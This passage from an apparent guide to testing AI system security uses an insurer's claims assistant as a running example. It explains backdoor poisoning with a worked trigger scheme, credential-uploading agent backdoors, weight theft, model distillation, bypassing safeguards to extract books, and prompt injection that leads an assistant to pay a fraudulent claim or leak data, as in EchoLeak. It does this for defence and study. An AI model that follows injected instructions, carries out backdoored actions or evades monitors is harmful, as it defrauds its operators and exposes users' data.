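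Commercial safeguards have not reliably prevented extraction. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from it, nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent. A famous novel is an extreme case, since copies and quotations of it are all over the web, whereas the insurer's model saw each claim at most a few times. But the results show that a model which usually declines to recite a text may still contain nearly all of it.

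To find out how much repetition affects memorisation, the insurer can plant invented claims in the training data before fine-tuning, some once and some ten times, each with a random reference number. If the model later completes a number, it must have memorised it. The testers also learn how many repetitions that took. Carlini and colleagues mention the drawback that this requires changing the training process. If the insurer has already fine-tuned the model, it must fine-tune it again.

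The surest defence is to keep personal details out of the fine-tuning data. The insurer can remove names, dates and duplicates from the 60,000 claims, and leave individual facts in the retrieval store, where permissions apply. Someone has to carry out and check the removal, and a rare accident may still identify its victim without her name. Filters that compare answers with the training data are easier to add, but they miss paraphrases. Training the model to refuse questions about past claimants is weaker still. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that a refusal rate measures whether a system follows a policy, and does not show that the information has gone.

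### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction can mean recovering some of a model's actual weights or training another model to imitate its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered weights from commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of numbers, say 1,024, into a score for each of perhaps 50,000 possible tokens. The scores for different prompts can therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than 1,024 full sets of scores can count those ways and so learn the model's width. The attacker can then work out the layer itself, up to a mathematical transformation that leaves its function unchanged.

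The researchers recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models for under 20 dollars, though a single layer is far from a working copy of a model. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than 2,000 dollars. The attack used interface features that revealed token probabilities and let users adjust them. OpenAI and Google restricted these features after hearing of the attack.

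An attacker can imitate a model using only its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities this way, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. This is one company's account of its competitors. If the figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A busy ordinary user could also reach that number, so a limit per account would have done little to prevent the copying.

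Whether copying by a paying user counts as unauthorised access depends on what the user obtains and how he got in. A customer who signs up honestly and trains a model on the answers may have broken his contract, but he has read only what he was allowed to read, so there is no failure of confidentiality as ISO/IEC 25010 defines it. If he recovers a layer of the weights, he has data that nobody authorised him to have, even though every question was permitted. If he uses a false identity, or connects from a country where the service is closed to him, the access itself is unauthorised. The owner can move this boundary by treating the answers in bulk as an asset and writing down how many one customer may collect and for what purpose, since without these limits the tester has no rule to test.

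For the claims assistant, the testers could ask 20,000 questions from claimants' accounts, fine-tune the public original on the answers, and compare the resulting copy with the assistant on 100 new claims. If the original agrees with the assistant on 80 of them and the copy agrees on 92, the copy has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, or 60 per cent. If it closes none of the gap, 20,000 questions were not enough for this team, but 200,000 might be. To make copying harder, the insurer can hide token probabilities, limit the number of questions and look for groups of linked accounts. Limits will inconvenience genuine heavy users, and looking for linked accounts means examining customers' behaviour more closely than some would like.

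### Stealing the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights from theft, defined by the attacker that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
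| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state institutions |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

These levels are more informative than a score such as 0.99 because each level is defined by the attackers it is meant to stop. They are harder to test, since testers cannot arrange for a foreign intelligence service to attack the system. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States to reach the highest level.

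The first draft of a standard for that level came out in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and is meant chiefly for laboratories close to automating AI research. Among other things, it requires:

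- a network with no outside connections, in shielded buildings without wireless devices
- "weight enclaves" within that network, where only tested and digitally signed code runs
- a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave
- two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights
- regular exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out

The speed limit is the most original of these, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose the insurer's weights take up 140 gigabytes and the limit is 10,000 bits per second, which allows a 2,000-character answer about every two seconds. Copying the weights out would take about three and a half years.

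This assumes that the thief needs the whole file. The draft warns that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. In the insurer's case the original model is public, so the thief needs only what fine-tuning changed. If the insurer used LoRA to protect past claimants against membership inference, that defence would make theft easier, because the additional weights might take up just 200 megabytes, which could leave under the same limit in about 44 hours.

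To test for exfiltration, the insurer puts a dummy file the same size as the model's weights beside them. Testers with an administrator's access try to get the file out all at once, in small pieces, hidden in log entries or through a backup, and record how much left before somebody stopped them. If nothing gets out, the test shows that these testers could not use those routes. Testing for a bribed technician or a tampered chip would require a different test, perhaps one that no private company can run.

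Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help. They have not set a figure for the speed limit, and they say that current AI chips do not meet all the requirements. The drawbacks go well beyond the cost of the buildings. Programmers may not work interactively inside an enclave, and training one model across several sites may become impossible. The SL5 network also has no connection to the public, so the claims assistant could not serve claimants from it.

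The insurer can still borrow the two-person rule. Its permission table requires two administrators to change the file of fine-tuned weights, but lets any one of them read it. An administrator who copied the file to a memory stick would be acting within her authorisation, and no access test would fail. Requiring two people for reading as well would prevent one administrator from copying the file alone, but a second administrator would then be needed whenever the model has to be restored from a backup.

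## Testing for unauthorised modification of data, models and instructions

The tester also attempts the other 30 combinations in the insurer's permission table, which concern changing an asset. She tries to replace a page in a neighbour's file while signed in as a claimant, correct a claim outside her caseload as a handler, and install new weights without a colleague as an administrator. These attempts test only the insurer's own systems. Someone can also alter a model before the insurer downloads it, or influence the assistant by adding a document that he is allowed to add.

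| Where the change happens | Who could make it | Test that would reveal it | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Claimants, garages and doctors whose documents end up in past claims; anyone whose website the model supplier copies | Trace records to their origin, count them by contributor and read a sample | Normal answers, except on a subject or phrase the attacker chose |
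| Labels | The people who assign them, or an intruder | Compare with a stored copy; have someone else label a sample | Mistakes concentrated in one kind of case |
| Fine-tuning | An administrator who starts the training run | Compare the run's data and settings with the approved ones | A model that behaves differently from one trained as approved |
| Stored weights | An administrator, or a thief with her login | Compare the file's fingerprint with the recorded one before loading it | A mismatch; users may notice nothing |
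| Third-party model files and packages | The supplier, or someone who breaks into its systems | Check signatures, scan for malware and backdoors, load the files on an isolated machine | Unexpected network connections, or odd behaviour after a trigger |
| System instructions | An administrator | Compare the text the model receives with the approved text | A sudden change in every conversation |
| Retrieval store | Claimants, handlers and the assistant's own account | Attempt forbidden edits; plant a false document and ask about it from other accounts | A false answer that leads back to one document |

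Integrity also covers computer error, so some tests need no attacker. In one, the tester cuts the power to the test copy halfway through installing new weights. Afterwards the assistant should run on the old weights or the new ones, or not start at all. If it loads a file that is half old and half new, it may still write fluent letters but get claims wrong.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Suppose the owner of a garage wants the assistant to approve his inflated invoices. He could plant a backdoor through the insurer's own training data:

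1. He chooses a trigger, the phrase "nearside alignment verified", and the behaviour he wants, which is payment without questions.
2. Over two years he prints the phrase on 300 genuine invoices, all so cheap that handlers pay them at once.
3. The insurer collects 60,000 past claims for fine-tuning, including his 300.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded decisions more probable. The phrase appears only in claims that the insurer paid promptly, so the model learns to associate it with payment. Claims without the phrase give the model no reason to change how it handles them.
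5. Once the assistant is in use, he prints the phrase on an invoice for work he never did.

Ordinary test claims do not contain the trigger phrase, and finding it by guessing is impractical. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Suppose an intruder changes the labels on 200 of the 40,000 photographs used to train the insurer's damage classifier. A second person who relabels a random sample of 1,000 photographs will find about five of them. If honest labellers get one photograph in a hundred wrong, she will also find about ten ordinary mistakes, and the five will stand out only if they have something in common, such as the make of car. Comparing all the labels with a copy stored when the labellers finished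 would reveal all 200, unless the attacker was one of the labellers.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The paper challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. For the two smaller models, they also tested each number of poisoned documents with half and double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each set-up, 72 in total.

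Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To detect the gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They regarded a rise of 50 after the trigger as a noticeable breakdown.

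With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents.

In fine-tuning tests closer to the insurer's situation, the team trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The insurer therefore cannot count on more claims to dilute the garage's invoices.

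The insurer can still look for poisoned claims. If 250 of the 60,000 past claims are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 720 has about a 95 per cent chance. The person reading the sample still has to recognise the poisoned claim, and an invoice for a small sum with an ordinary phrase on it looks like any other. Counting the claims from each garage may work better, because few garages will have supplied several hundred.

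The study is weaker evidence about harmful behaviour. Its main experiments measured only gibberish output, which is easy to teach, and did not include the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

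Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any document into a particular developer's training set, not the number of documents they need.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

That difficulty may be smaller than it sounds. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections as a way to insert text into training data. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of a sample of web pages. They then replaced real comments with their own text in saved copies of such pages. Of these insertions, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to select training data. Multiplying these figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of success. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would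 have to try roughly 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting.

An attacker who poisons a model may still fail if later training removes the effect. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one company over another, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, but a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

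Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when its task mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

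Allowing 32 attempts can make the attack look more reliable than it is. An agent that runs the command 8 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of running it at least once in 32 attempts. A real attacker, however, may need only one success.

Most of the poisoned documents in the successful attack looked like routine technical writing, such as a note about a software update, and stated the rule in passing. This approach worked far better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, which achieved only 3.2 per cent. A filter that looks for suspicious dialogues would therefore miss the stronger attack.

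The experiments also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, a result based on a single training run. Hu and colleagues show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, but they do not show that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a reliable one.

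Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning takes fewer examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often uploaded credentials without the trigger too, which would make the attack easier to notice.

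*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) qualifies the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. It describes models fine-tuned to answer users called Michael in German. The effect held up with 1,500 poisoned examples among 400,000 clean ones, but with 500 it weakened as clean examples were added and the average training step came to include less than one poisoned example. One model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples did not learn the behaviour. Since the number required depends on the behaviour, the model and the mixture, the insurer should not treat any of these figures as a safe limit.

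### What a hash or a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. If someone changes a single weight, the fingerprint will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The insurer records the hash when two administrators approve a set of weights, then checks the weights against it each time the assistant loads them. The recorded hash must be stored where anyone who can replace the weights can't change it, or an attacker will replace both.

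A digital signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file. The model supplier signs the hash with a private key that only it should hold, and the insurer checks the signature with the matching public key. Because a model usually consists of several files, signing works best when the supplier signs a list of all the files and their hashes. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal changes to the settings file or accompanying code.

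To test the check, the insurer's tester tries to install five versions of the model:

- one with a single altered byte
- one with no signature
- one signed with the wrong key
- one with an extra file that is not on the signed list
- an old version with a genuine signature and a known flaw

The system should refuse them all. The old version is the most likely to be accepted, because its signature is valid and only a separate version check can stop it.

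A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the files since the key's owner signed them, provided that nobody stole the key, but it doesn't rule out earlier tampering. If someone poisoned the training data, the supplier will have signed the poisoned model, perhaps without knowing it. In the attack that Pallakonda and colleagues describe, the publisher is the attacker, so its signature would be genuine.

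A provenance record covers some of that earlier history. It lists the hashes of the original model and the training data, the training code and settings, and who started the run and when. The training system signs the record automatically. If the insurer later discovers the garage's invoices, the record shows which versions of the assistant were trained on them. But the record can be accurate even if the dataset it lists is poisoned. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens from the web, the record can identify the collection, but nobody has read all of it.

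Repeating the training run is also an unreliable check on the record. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, four runs used the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples and differed only in their random starting point. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, yet the backdoor worked 23 per cent of the time in one run and 99.7 per cent in another. A repeat run might therefore look harmless even if the original run produced a model with a working backdoor.

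### Changes that arrive from a supplier

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malicious code in the files around them. Such code can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners check for it, and the insurer can also load a new model on an isolated machine and watch for attempts to open network connections, but neither test shows whether the weights are poisoned.

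An official release can contain malicious content. In July 2025 Amazon Web Services disclosed that someone had exploited an access token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into the public code repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor. An automated process then included the code in version 1.84. The code contained a prompt that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the code from running, and customers' systems were unaffected.

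Customers could have confirmed that version 1.84 came from Amazon and still installed the unauthorised change. A stranger had already gained permission to change the code, and nobody stopped the change before release. The insurer can test its own process by adding a harmless, unapproved line to a test copy of its code. If the line appears in the next build, a malicious change could also get through.

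### How well tests find backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the scanner uses this to recover them. It gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways, which often produces pieces of the poisoned data. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and tests each as a trigger.

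When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model gives the trigger unusually little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs. It does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

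Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports that it is effective and has a low false-positive rate. A low measured rate is weak evidence if a test includes few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about an 11 per cent chance of flagging none of ten clean models.

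Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds phrases that resemble the trigger. For a backdoor set off by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the phrases pointed to role-play in archaic language, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to find the actual trigger.

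Other detectors also raise false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In a test that included different training speeds, the method flagged two of six clean models because its baseline for "clean" came from models trained in only one way. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner tested on three backdoored and five clean models rated clean ones "suspicious". During its development, a harmless tutorial on text encoding had also set off an alarm.

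A forum post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. One reason it gives is that models have many harmless triggers. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and only the intent behind this behaviour distinguishes it from a backdoor. This is a fair objection to any scanner said to recognise malice. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results count against this, at least for backdoors planted without any effort to evade their scanner.

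The insurer can test how well a scanner works on its own model by fine-tuning one copy on clean data and several others with backdoors it has invented, including one that makes small payments, and then scanning them all. If the scanner misses the invented backdoors, a clean result for the real assistant is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### Watching what the assistant does

Monitoring the assistant's actions can catch a backdoor that the scanner missed. Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned agents uploaded credentials in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered conversations, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it. The team also ran 18 standard benchmarks, which did not expose the agents. The team's monitor examines each tool call before it runs and ignores the replies. A small classifier marks calls as safe, doubtful or critical, and a language model uses the conversation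 to check whether the user's request justifies the critical ones.

This monitor caught every malicious call in a test of 10,007 calls and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones. If the claims assistant made 2,000 legitimate calls a day, the monitor would raise about 35 false alarms, compared with over 300 from the classifier alone. However, all the malicious calls in the test were the same upload command, so the result does not show how well the monitor would detect other malicious calls. A false payment of 400 euros, for instance, looks much more like the assistant's normal work than an upload of passwords does.

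The tester can also make the model's choice of words more random and give it ordinary tasks. At one such setting, one of the poisoned agents uploaded credentials without the trigger in about 1.3 per cent of conversations, or six or seven times in 500. Further training roughly halved this rate, so an attacker can use it to reduce the risk of detection.

*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors with a technique that many operators already use to speed up a model. A small "draft" model suggests the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. If a trigger makes the large model behave strangely, the large model rejects far more suggestions than usual. In the main experiments, the method missed 0.0 to 0.3 per cent of triggered requests. Most false alarms came from short answers. The method can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, because the two models then agree, so the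 insurer should not take both from the same supplier without also checking the draft model.

### Planting false information in the retrieval store

An attacker who changes the retrieval store can affect the assistant's answers without waiting for a model to be trained. Suppose a claimant uploads a forged letter stating that the insurer has waived the excess, the part of each loss that a customer pays herself. The assistant may repeat this the next time someone asks about her claim. The permission table allows her to add documents to her own file, so the upload is authorised even though the letter is forged. Integrity fails if the letter overwrites the policy terms or changes the assistant's answers to other customers.

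The tester uploads such a letter from an invented claimant's account and asks about the excess from 50 other accounts. None of the answers should change. She then deletes the letter and asks again from the first account, because the false waiver may persist even after the letter has gone from the file. The assistant can write notes on a claim and may have copied the waiver into one, and the system's search index may still hold passages from the letter.

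The insurer can detect unnoticed changes by storing a hash of each document on arrival and regularly checking all 20,000 files against these hashes. Legitimate corrections will also cause mismatches, so each correction needs a record of who made it. Documents containing commands addressed to the model require a different test, because they can affect its behaviour without changing anything in the store.

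### Grok's altered instructions

The system instructions can be the easiest part of an AI system to change and among the most powerful, since a few sentences affect every conversation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that on 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers users on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

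VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement from xAI that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called it an unauthorised modification that violated its internal policies, and said its review process for prompt changes was "circumvented in this incident". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that xAI reversed the change.

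On this account, integrity, in the sense of ISO/IEC 25010, failed even though the person responsible was apparently an employee. Permission to work on the prompt did not include permission to skip the review. The change was in the instructions, so comparing the weights with their recorded hash would not have detected it, and neither would a backdoor scan.

xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and, as Gonzales reported for the news site eWeek, set up round-the-clock monitoring. The additional checks address the control that failed, provided that the system enforces them. A review that employees are merely told to complete can be skipped again. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticise them, but doesn't prove that the published text is the one in use. Monitoring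 cannot prevent a change, though it could shorten the time before somebody reverses it.

These measures are hard to judge fully because, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, xAI did not disclose who made the change or how. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February.

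The insurer can test the same controls on its assistant. One administrator, acting alone, tries to change the instructions, first through the normal tool, then by editing the file directly and by using the emergency procedure. The tester then bypasses the controls, adds a harmless sentence to the instructions in the test copy, and measures how long an alarm takes to sound. The alarm should compare the text the model receives with the approved text, because another program may add a sentence later, even if the file on the server is correct.

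### Telling tampering from an authorised mistake

A harmful change can still be an authorised one. The title of The Decoder's article indicates that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompt after racist responses. If the company had approved those changes, integrity as ISO defines it had not failed, and the remedy would be better testing before release rather than stronger access controls.

Change control makes this distinction possible. For each change to the weights, the instructions or the training data, the insurer records the exact new version and its hash, the reason, the test results, the two administrators who approved it and the time it went live. When the assistant misbehaves, an investigator computes the hash of what is running and looks for it in the records.

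Suppose the assistant starts paying up to 500 euros for each document instead of each claim. If the running instructions match no approved version, someone changed them without permission or a fault corrupted them. If they match a version that two administrators approved on Monday, the change was authorised and the administrators overlooked a mistake. If they match a version from last year, somebody may have restored an old backup, and the investigator has to find out whether that person was allowed to do so. If both the instructions and the weights are the approved ones, the cause may be a document in the retrieval store, or a backdoor that was already in the weights when the administrators approved them.

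The records also help when only one administrator is available on a Sunday night to correct a harmful instruction. The insurer can let one person restore the previous approved version but still require two people to approve anything new. This is safe only if the insurer removes versions with known flaws from the list of approved versions, because otherwise an attacker with one administrator's login could restore them.

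A record can name two administrators when only one of them made the decision. One may have used the other's login, which would make the change unauthorised. Or the second may have approved the change after reading only its description, "correct spelling in greeting", when it also raised the payment limit. The permission table requires two administrators but does not require both to read the change. The insurer should add that rule and have the system show each approver the exact words that will change.

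## Testing resistance to attacks through ordinary inputs

A claimant can seek money he is not owed by writing a document that the assistant will act on and uploading it to his own claim. This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The claimant does not need access to the weights, the system instructions or anyone else's file. Attempts to break the permission table will not reveal the attack, because the table allows every claimant to upload documents to his own claim.

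### From an uploaded letter to a payment

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. In the claims assistant, the system instructions come first, then the customer's question, then the passages from the retrieval store. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Training gives the model only a tendency to give the insurer's instructions more weight than a sentence in a letter, so some wordings will overcome it.

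Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs put customers' text directly into commands. Programmers could fix it by checking the format of the input or by sending the command and the customer's text separately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that format checks do not work reliably for prompts, since natural language has no fixed format.

In the claims assistant, the attack takes four steps:

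1. A claimant reports a scratched bumper and uploads what looks like a letter from a garage. Some of its sentences are addressed to the assistant.
2. He asks how his claim is going. The store checks that he may read his own file, which he may, and returns passages that include the letter.
3. The model processes the letter together with the insurer's instructions. If it treats the letter's requests as part of its task, it sends an order to pay 480 euros.
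4. The payment system checks who sent the order. The credentials are the assistant's, they are valid, and the sum is within the limit of 500 euros per claim, so it pays.

Every check worked as designed, but none established on whose behalf the assistant was acting. The assistant has permission to make payments and the claimant does not. Security specialists call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. The payment is an unauthorised change to the insurer's records, so it is an integrity failure, whether or not the evaluator also counts it as a robustness failure.

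The same method can disclose data. When the assistant is working for a handler, it is allowed to read the several hundred files in her caseload and add notes to the claim she is working on. A claimant's document could lead it to copy another claimant's diagnosis into a note on his own claim, which he is allowed to read. He would then have access that nobody gave him, although no single step breaks a rule.

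### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about her work, Copilot could fetch the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential details into its answer. The answer was formatted so that the employee's own software sent those details to the attacker when it displayed the answer, without her clicking on anything.

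Copilot had three relevant defences: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites the program could contact. According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers got past each defence with a variant it did not cover. Microsoft fixed the weakness in May, disclosed it on 11 June, and said it knew of no case of its use against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in commercial use, although researchers carried out the extraction.

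*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the severity of the email attack at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (high). The paper also describes a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, again by email, that succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. In that attack, the data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace in its own network records.

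An access test would have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot was allowed to read the files and the employee was allowed to question it. The attack needed confidential data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out, all in the same conversation. To test the claims assistant for this, the tester puts a unique phrase in a confidential file and a malicious document in another file, then asks ordinary questions from a handler's account. She monitors every outgoing connection from the test copy, including those the handler's browser makes to display the answer.

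### Altered pictures

The insurer's damage classifier has no instructions to override, but an attacker can still mislead it by changing a photograph slightly. Researchers test this by setting a limit on the change. A colour value in a digital picture usually runs from 0 to 255. With a limit of ε = 4/255, the attacker may raise or lower every value by at most 4, which people rarely notice. The measure is

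robust accuracy = pictures still classified correctly after the attack / all pictures tested.

To calculate the attack, the tester works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the classifier's error. She then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any that have crossed the limit back within it, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. Since one method may fail where another succeeds, researchers generally rely on AutoAttack, a set of attacks. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test of this kind.

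Image classifiers still do badly on slightly altered images, even when their developers trained them to resist such changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares published classifiers on 1,000 everyday photographs, with alterations limited to 4/255. Eleven of them classified 70 to 79 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 39 to 54 per cent under AutoAttack. The comparison excludes some strong models, so the best result to date is probably higher.

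The result also depends on the attack. One of the eleven classifiers was right 48.4 per cent of the time under a single well-known attack with 100 steps, and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack. A supplier who reported only the first figure would have overstated the classifier's accuracy under attack by six percentage points.

Accuracy under attack also depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change the picture. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47 to 11 per cent as this limit rose. On a harder set of pictures, a network trained against a quick one-step attack scored 23 per cent at the smallest limit and zero at the largest, where a network trained against a ten-step attack scored 4 per cent. Training against attacks usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures as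 well, so the insurer's system would make more mistakes on honest customers' cars.

A policyholder does not have to respect the test's limit on how much an image may change. He can photograph the dent under a harsh lamp or put tape beside it, and choose the most convincing of fifty pictures. Accuracy under bounded changes is a fair way to compare two classifiers, but it does not predict how often fraud will succeed. The insurer's testers should also try large, visible changes that a person could make in a car park.

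### How often prompt injection succeeds

There is no equivalent limit for text, because a small change of wording can completely alter the meaning. Testers therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as agents. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 3 per cent of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

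Attacks that worked on the most robust models also succeeded in 44 to 81 per cent of attempts on other models, while attacks that worked on weaker models rarely succeeded on stronger ones. Testers who develop attacks only on weak models may therefore learn little about how well stronger models resist attack.

The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, turned the attacks that transferred best into a benchmark. AI developers now report results on it in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that an attacker succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 reported 1.0 per cent within 15 attempts for that model and, this time, 4.8 per cent for Opus 5.

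The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled in under two months, mainly because Gray Swan had updated the attacks. The benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The test conditions had also changed slightly, since an older model now answered some of the requests that safety filters had blocked. A published rate applies to a specific model and list of attacks, so it becomes outdated when the list does.

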